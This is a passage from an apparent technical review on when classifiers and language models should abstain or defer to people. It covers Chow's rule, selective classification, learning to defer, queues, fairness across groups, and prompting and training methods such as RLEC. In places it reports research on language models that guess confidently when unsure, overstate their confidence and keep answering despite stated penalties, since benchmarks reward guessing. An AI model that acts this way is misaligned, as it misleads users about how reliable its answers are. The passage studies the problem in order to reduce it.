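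The third option is to let users set the trade-off themselves. ChatGPT already had custom instructions at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI responded to the episode by promising a choice of default personalities, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The adjustable weights in Shen and colleagues' model could serve the same purpose. Users can easily inspect and correct a setting, and the system does not have to infer it from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the elicitation studies found that people struggle to state cost ratios, and the same person may want a quick guess about a film and a careful answer about a medicine.

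Many people will never open the settings, so the default still matters. Suppose a quarter of users in each group change the setting when the default doesn't suit them. If the default is to answer, the average in the 70% example is 0.32 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the default is silence, it is 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08. Silence remains the better default unless everyone whom the default doesn't suit changes the setting, even though four users in five would vote against silence.

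## Abstaining and passing cases to a person

A system can abstain, which means declining to decide a case, or defer, which means passing the case to a person or another system. Either can prevent mistakes on cases the system is unsure about, but each has drawbacks, such as taking up a doctor's time or making a patient wait.

### Chow's rule

Suppose every mistake costs 1, every correct answer costs nothing and every rejected case costs d. If the system's best guess has a 70% chance of being right, answering costs 0.3 on average, so the system should reject the case if d is below 0.3 and answer otherwise. In general, it should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds d, which is Chow's rule, from his 1970 paper. With only two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so rejection never lowers the average cost when d is 0.5 or more.

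The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if d is 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, so it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

When the two errors have different costs, the system should reject a case if d is lower than both the expected cost of flagging the patient, (1 − p) × C_FP, and that of leaving them alone, p × C_FN. With p again as the probability of illness, this is true when

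d / C_FN < p < 1 − d / C_FP

Two thresholds therefore replace the basic one. The table uses the costs from the first example, 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

| Cost of rejection (d) | Leave alone below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.95 or more | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A system that can't pass cases to a doctor flags every patient whose probability of being ill is above 4.8%. If it can pass them on at a cost d of 0.5, it flags patients itself only above 50%, and the doctor sees everyone between 2.5% and 50%. Most of those patients are healthy. Once d reaches 20/21, or about 0.95, passing a case on never has a lower expected cost than the system's best guess.

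A referral may also cost an ill patient more than a healthy one, because it delays treatment. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulae for this case. If a referral costs 0.5 for a healthy patient and 2 for an ill one, the range of risk that warrants referral shrinks to between 2.7% and 20%. A patient with a 30% risk should then start treatment without waiting for the doctor.

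All this requires a value for d, which users may find as hard to state as the cost ratio. The choice matters because a patient with a 30% risk goes to the doctor if d is 0.5 but not if d is 0.8.

### Choosing an error rate instead

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to put a number on how bad a mistake or a handover would be. The paper instead describes a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence the system needs before it answers usually lowers both. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

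A designer can set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it must answer (its coverage) and minimize its errors. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches. When the two kinds of error have unequal and unknown costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the share of abstentions separately for each class.

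Such targets still imply a value for d. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network on about 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among only the photographs that each looser target adds.

| Target error rate | Photographs answered | Error rate among them | Error rate among those added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | |
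| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

Under Chow's rule, the system should stop answering when the next photograph's chance of error reaches d. Loosening the target by one point, from 5% to 6%, adds photographs that the system gets wrong about half the time. That figure is approximate because there are fewer than 100 of them. The change makes sense only if rejecting a photograph is at least half as bad as a mistake. A designer who can't put a number on d can still look at this column and ask users whether they would want answers that are wrong that often.

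### Guaranteed error rates

An error rate measured on past cases may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes labelled cases, sorts them by the model's confidence and searches for the lowest cut-off that passes a statistical test. The test estimates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the mistakes among the cases above the cut-off. For example, a model with a 1% error rate would get 300 cases in a row right only 5% of the time, so a model that does this probably has an error rate below 1%. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method uses a stricter test. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the network answered almost 60% of the pictures, and the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right label would be among its top five guesses for at least 98% of those it answered.

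Many system designers skip the test. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* by picking the cut-off that met the target error rate on 200 labelled cases. The true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

An overall error rate counts misses and false alarms equally. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a separate limit on each. If no pair of cut-offs passes the method's test, the system abstains on every case.

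These guarantees depend on future cases coming from the same source as the labelled ones. Zhou and Wang tested this with recordings of faulty machines and with AI-generated images. When the new cases came from unfamiliar types of machine or image generator, even the methods with guarantees exceeded their targets in 9% to 30% of trials, far more often than the guarantees allow. A more cautious cut-off for each group fixed this, but the system then answered far fewer cases.

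A model can also give a confident answer to an unfamiliar case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where similar cases have different answers, from novelty, where the case resembles nothing in the training data. Most classifiers learn only how to separate the classes, so their confidence drops when a case is ambiguous but can stay high when it is novel. A hospital that buys a new X-ray scanner may therefore need a separate model to check whether each image resembles the classifier's training images.

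### Would the person do better?

Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same cost, but a person who takes over will do better on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a system that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the system should decide those cases itself despite its low confidence.

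They call their approach learning to defer. It trains the system to lower the total loss of the system and the person together:

total loss = sum over cases of (1 − s) × system's loss + s × (person's loss + fee)

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides, and the fee covers the person's time. If the person's loss is the same for every case, the last bracket is a constant d, and the problem reduces to the one Chow solved.

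Suppose patients A and B each have a 10% chance of illness, the error costs are the same as before, and the fee is 0.3. The patients have different symptoms, and the doctor is much better at recognising the illness in patient A.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's chance of catching the illness | 95% | 60% |
| Doctor's chance of a false alarm if healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost if the system flags the patient | 0.90 | 0.90 |
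| Expected cost if the doctor decides | 0.49 | 1.19 |

For patient B, the doctor's cost is 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.8 for misses, 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 for false alarms and 0.3 for time, a total of 1.19. The system should refer A and flag B itself. Chow's rule with a d of 0.5 would refer both, because the system's uncertainty is the same for each.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a practical way to train such a system by adding "defer" to the network's list of possible answers. On each training example, the loss is lower when the network gives a high probability to the true answer and, if the person got that example right, to "defer". Suppose the two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the person is right 70% of the time on such cases. The ideal outputs are these three numbers divided by their sum, or 35%, 24% and 41%,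 so the network defers because "defer" has the highest output. This version treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a more general one accepts any table of costs.

Training both parts together lets a simple model concentrate on the cases the person handles badly. In simulations with linear models, this raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over training a classifier separately and comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's.

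### Results with simulated and real experts

Early experiments mostly used simulated people. Madras and colleagues tested predictions of reoffending and of serious illness, and used a second model to simulate the judge or doctor. In one test, they reversed 30% of the second model's decisions for one group, such as younger defendants. The system learned to refer fewer cases from that group, and the best combinations of system and simulated person were more accurate than either alone. But in the reoffending data, the simulated judge's inputs also included whether each defendant later committed a violent crime, which is part of the outcome being predicted.

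Mozannar and Sontag simulated people more realistically by drawing answers at random from those that about fifty crowdworkers had given for each CIFAR-10 photograph. A typical worker was right 95.2% of the time. Their combined system was right 96.3% of the time, while comparing separate confidence scores reached 95.1%, no better than the worker alone. However, their system referred 48% of photographs to a person, and the other method referred 21%. Avoiding each extra mistake took about 23 extra referrals, which is justified only if a mistake is more than about 23 times as bad as a referral.

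The best recent test of learning to defer with real experts' readings had a mixed result. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. For each X-ray, the system had to decide who should judge whether each of 14 conditions was present.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
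| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| AI or unaided radiologists, chosen case by case | 92.0% |
| AI, unaided radiologists or radiologists with AI help, chosen case by case | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral did not improve accuracy, but adding the option of showing the radiologist the AI's opinion raised it by more than five percentage points. The system referred 38% of decisions. However, a version given only the condition in question, with no information about the X-ray, also reached 97.5% accuracy, so a fixed list of whom to trust for each condition could have done as well. Oddly, ordinary deferral didn't benefit from such a list too. Sun and colleagues suspect that it fitted accidental patterns in a small dataset.

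The "radiologist" in this test was also the pooled opinion of several people, since too few X-rays had readings from any one of them. A hospital can't refer a case to a pooled opinion. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the human readers, but for those datasets Sun and colleagues had to simulate the AI's answers and its effect on the readers. Nobody in these tests received a referred case, so we can't learn from them how doctors respond when most of their work consists of cases that were difficult for a machine.

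*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* tests a simpler form of abstention in daily practice, covering more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The AI marked scans as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and gave no prediction for the others. This two-threshold design follows *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested it on past scans. Because the AI abstains based on its own confidence, without estimating how well the radiologist would do, the study tests Chow's idea but not learning to defer.

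Deferral can't help much when people and models find the same cases hard. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time on the cases it refers to a doctor. If the doctor is right 90% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on those cases, referring 100 of them prevents 5 mistakes, rather than the 30 that the doctor's overall accuracy would suggest. The designer can find this out only by collecting the doctor's answers on such cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its theory assumes that experts' answers have been collected, that experts keep behaving the same way and that experts are available when needed.

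### Training for the team

In many workplaces, the person decides when to rely on the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a user who sees a recommendation with a confidence score and either accepts it or solves the task unaided. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the task costs an extra λ in effort, and the user gets it right with probability a. A rational user who trusts the score accepts when it is at least

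a − λ / (1 + β)

With a perfect user, an effort cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the cut-off is 75%. Below it, the user ignores the recommendation, so its accuracy doesn't matter. A model that is less accurate below 75% but makes more correct recommendations above it could therefore be more useful to the user.

Bansal and colleagues trained linear models and small neural networks on log loss, then trained them further on a team-utility objective. This objective replaces the fixed payoff for an accepted recommendation with a score based on the probability the model gave to the true answer. The linear models' results on four real datasets, with the settings above, were:

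| Prediction task | Team objective, before and after | Actual payoffs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
| German credit | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |

The objective improved or stayed level, but the actual payoffs fell on all four. They also fell for the neural networks. On the FICO data, the retrained model always had low confidence, so the user handled every case and earned 0.500. With the original model, the team had earned 0.575.

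The objective itself may explain part of this. Suppose the model is right on 80% of some group of cases and reports 80% confidence. Accepting its recommendations earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. But the objective gives a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 when the model is right and 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 when it is wrong, which averages only 0.36. That is less than the 0.5 for leaving the case to the user. If the model reports 100% confidence, the average rises to 0.6. The objective therefore rewards overstated confidence, as scoring forecasts by their absolute error does, and the retrained models did make more high-confidence predictions.

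A less accurate model can still be the better one for a person to work with. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate this, actual payoffs rose from 0.593 to 0.654 although accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the linear models with the highest actual payoffs, using simplified data with two features. This improved payoffs on two of the four real tasks, by less than 0.01 each. All these experiments used formulas in place of users, so the results can't show how real people would respond to a model trained this way.

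### Queues

The cost of a referral rises when reviewers are busy. Suppose a mistake costs 20, a review costs 1, each hour of waiting costs 0.5 and the reviewer handles one case an hour. If no cases are waiting, the system should refer a case when its chance of being wrong is above 1/20, or 5%. If eight cases are waiting, the new one waits eight hours, which adds 4 to the cost of referring it and raises the cut-off to 5/20, or 25%. The cut-off should be higher still if the new case will delay others that arrive later.

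In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best policy for referring a language model's questions to human reviewers. Under this policy, the model refers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the combined cost of the review and all the extra waiting it will cause. When they tested a version of the policy on 50,000 medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made a large difference if reviewers couldn't keep up and none if they could.

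The system also has to learn how reliable its confidence is, and only reviewed cases show whether its answers were right. If it does well by luck on a few early cases, it may stop referring similar ones, and its overestimate of its accuracy would then never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it refers more cases at first. The theory solves the problem of queues, but it assumes that reviewers are always right and so leaves out the differences between people that learning to defer tries to exploit.

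### Unequal abstention across groups

Abstention can improve accuracy on average while making it worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on five datasets. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

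The reason is that the model is often confidently wrong about the group it handles worst. Suppose it abstains on all its unsure answers for two groups of 100 patients:

| | Most patients | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 70 | 10 |
| Unsure and right | 15 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy before abstaining | 85% | 40% |
| Accuracy after abstaining | 93% | 25% |

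Jones and colleagues found that more abstention lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in a task about hair colour in photographs. In a language task, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

Their remedy is to reduce the gap before adding abstention. They trained models to lower the loss of whichever group was doing worst, and abstention then helped every group. This training requires a group label for each example, which designers often lack. Other researchers have designed abstention rules that balance groups directly, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that fairness tests usually cover only broad groups and can miss harm to smaller groups within them.

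Adding a fair reviewer doesn't necessarily make a system fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for offensive tweets, which wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets. The gap in false positive rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system chose between them by comparing their confidence, the gap was 0.45. A designer therefore has to measure the combined system's errors for each group.

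Learning to defer can also narrow such gaps, because it can send fewer cases to a person who treats one group badly. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served group. Equal accuracy can still leave one group worse off. If the system refers 10% of one group and 40% of another, and each referral means a loss of 0.5 for the patient in delay and extra appointments, the average loss per patient from referrals is 0.05 in the first group and 0.20 in the second.

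## Language models told the price of a wrong answer

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", and users can state in the prompt how serious a mistake would be. In principle, the model could then adjust its own threshold for answering, whereas an X-ray classifier can't take such an instruction and needs someone to set its threshold. In practice, many language models barely respond to this information, partly because of how developers score and train them.

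### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns slightly more on average than abstaining. The same is true of any question the model might get right. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure gets a higher score than the one that abstains. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a blank answer guarantees a zero, in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*.

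Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer with factual errors, but "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

Hallucinations originate in the first stage of training, not in scoring. In this stage, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern from which it could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but this will lower its test scores.

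### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect an answer to earn

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t.

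| Confidence target | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The decision rule is Chow's, and some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the step of telling the model the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often guesses scores best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains scores best when it is high. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can be the best at every level. Their ideal, which they call behavioural calibration, is that the model answers when its chance of being right is above the confidence target and abstains otherwise, whatever the target is. A tester can check for this by comparing error rates at different targets,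 without asking the model for a probability.

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Real users rarely state a confidence target, so a test that includes one is unlike ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores how serious a mistake is. Overstating how many people a lift can carry is much worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. And a model can express doubt without abstaining, by hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant.

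### Models that answer anyway

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Its method, RiskEval, sets a penalty of up to 100 points, lets the model answer or abstain, and asks how confident it is. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of fields). At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

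Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify answering at that penalty. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
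| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The models clearly lost points unnecessarily. But the gains from the rule are weak evidence that their stated confidence was accurate, because any rule that made them abstain more would have helped. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, better than any figure in the table. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. Even with the rule, Qwen3-Next had the lowest score of the four, presumably because it was so confident in its wrong answers that many of them passed the rule.

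### When confidence does affect the decision

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

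GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and 10 more points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could alter, to show that confidence influences whether a model abstains and isn't just correlated with it. They measured how that activity differed between questions the model answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the new questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

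However, GPT-4o often abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. Abstaining therefore lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only for someone who minds a wrong answer at least about 1.5 times as much as they value a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 60%.

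These results don't contradict RiskEval, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the penalty has little effect on how many it skips. The instructions also differed. RiskEval's models had to work out that a penalty of 9 means a threshold of 90%, while the prompt in Kumaran and colleagues' last experiment stated the threshold, and the models did abstain according to it.

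Even then, the wording mattered a lot. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. If a designer tries one prompt and sees no effect, a different wording may still work.

### Tests on leading models in 2026

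Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the 2025 paper in *Nature* in April, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call a question that comes with its scoring rules an "open rubric". They also simplify the rules so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. This leads to the same decisions as the penalty, without the model having to convert a penalty into a threshold.

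They tried this on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. The researchers also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. These are the average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with the check |
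|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Unlike the models in RiskEval, all four responded to the stated scoring and did better with it, but they didn't respond enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

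The experiment's main purpose was to show how scoring affects what developers adopt. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check reduced wrong answers but also right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have left the check out. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result for zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the check picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

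More direct evidence for the point about accuracy comes from Kalai and colleagues, who compared two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
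| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini, unless both have to guess. The table also complicates the claim that benchmarks keep models hallucinating. Benchmarks put pressure on developers, but developers can evidently resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of these questions, even though almost no popular benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

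### Adding payoffs and principles to a prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, tells it how many points each outcome earns or loses, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model was more than 70% likely to be right. The questions came from PopQA, which concentrates on obscure facts.

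The last column of this table gives the average payoff under those rules, calculated from their results for GPT-5-mini. The third row shows a method that announces no payoffs, ranks the answers by stated confidence, and keeps as many as I-CALM did.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told it may say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
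| Most confident answers only | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |

Under I-CALM's own payoffs, simply permitting GPT-5-mini to say "I don't know" worked best. I-CALM earned slightly less than the 0.40 that never answering would have earned, so the model was still answering too often.

It was also the model on which I-CALM worked least well of the three. When a small Llama model was allowed to say "I don't know", it abstained on 99.8% of questions, too many to be useful. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM was 28.7% better than confidence ranking at separating answers that would be wrong from those that would be right. Of its three parts, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect. A prompt can clearly change how often a model abstains, but the same wording can have too little effect on one model and far too much on another, so a designer has to measure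 the result for each model.

### Training with a fixed penalty or a confidence score

Developers can also put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model responds to many questions, and training makes the responses that earn more reward more likely. The usual reward counts only right answers, which encourages guessing for the same reason that benchmarks do. The TruthRL method gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure. As He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a fixed penalty suits only one attitude to risk. Someone who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure needs one trained with a different penalty.

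RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence c with each answer. The reward is 2c − c² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%. The average reward also rises when the model is right more often, so training encourages accurate answers as well as accurate confidence. A separate program can then hide any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's target, which is a form of weighting after training.

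Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula from users' confidence targets. They imagine users with every possible target, calculate the reward the model would get from each by answering only when its stated confidence meets that user's target, and average the rewards. If the targets are spread evenly, the average is RLCR's reward, just as squared error is an average over users of a classifier. If more users have targets near 0% or 100%, the average resembles log loss.

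They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could abstain. On a hard maths test the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. (These factors assume that the published figures, 0.806 and 0.207, are natural logarithms.) On SimpleQA, which doesn't test maths, the small model was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

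That last comparison makes the small model look better than it is. It answers few SimpleQA questions correctly, and a model that is almost always wrong can be well calibrated by always stating a low confidence. A large model that can answer about half of the questions has to distinguish those from the rest. The improvement on maths is better evidence, because the ratio can rise only if the model abstains more on questions it would get wrong.

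### How training erased the penalty

Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method, explicit risk thresholding, which put a randomly chosen target in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty. It failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even at a target of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. They blamed the difficulty of learning so many targets at once. Other researchers suspected that one model lacks the capacity to suit every attitude to risk.

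He and colleagues found a simpler cause in the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four responses in a group of eight are wrong and the other four say "I don't know".

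| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Wrong answer, minus the average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing | −1 | −1 |

The penalty is nine times as large in the second column, but the model gets the same push away from the wrong answer. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. If all the responses earn the same reward, the group has no effect on training. The penalty's size has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on, so the model was trained almost as if the many penalties it was told about were all the same.

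Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This restores the penalty's size but creates a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. A few prompts with high targets can then dominate training and make it unstable. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t keeps the penalty below 1:

| Target | Right and wrong, original rewards | Right and wrong, multiplied by 1 − t |
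|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

Answering is still the better choice exactly when the chance of being right is above t, since multiplying all the rewards for one target by the same number doesn't change which choice is best. The scaling does change what the model learns, as the scale of the weights did in Gans's analysis of classifiers. The model soon learned to distinguish the targets with the original rewards, but its abstention rate swung wildly. With the reduced rewards, it hardly learned to distinguish them. RLEC therefore starts with the original rewards and gradually moves to the reduced ones.

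### How well RLEC follows a target

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions with targets from 0% to 90%. They then tested them on eight benchmarks. With RLEC, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. With TruthRL, explicit risk thresholding or ordinary training, there was almost no change. When forced to answer every question, the RLEC model got 57.4% right, nearly as many as the 58.2% after ordinary training.

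An average accuracy of 81% is still well short of 90%, and accuracy varies widely between subjects. This table gives results for the smaller model. The shortfall is how far its accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets, with targets it met counted as zero. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

| Benchmark | Accuracy if forced to answer | Average shortfall | Score |
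|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.2% | 0 points | 0.477 |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | 67.6% | 1.0 | 0.264 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.2% | 15.7 | −0.016 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | 4.8% | 38.1 | −0.107 |

The target had almost no useful effect on questions about obscure facts, which are the ones where people worry about hallucinations. A model whose answers were right 5% of the time at every target would have an average shortfall of 40.5 points, hardly worse than RLEC's 38.1. The larger model did little better, with a shortfall of 36.8.

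A model can also meet an accuracy target on average while answering questions it should decline. Suppose it answers 90 easy questions with a 99% chance of being right on each, and 10 hard ones with a 20% chance. Its accuracy is 91%, which meets a target of 90%, but it should have abstained on all ten hard questions. A user who asks one of those gets no benefit from the other 90. The score counts such answers against the model, so it is the better of the two measures.

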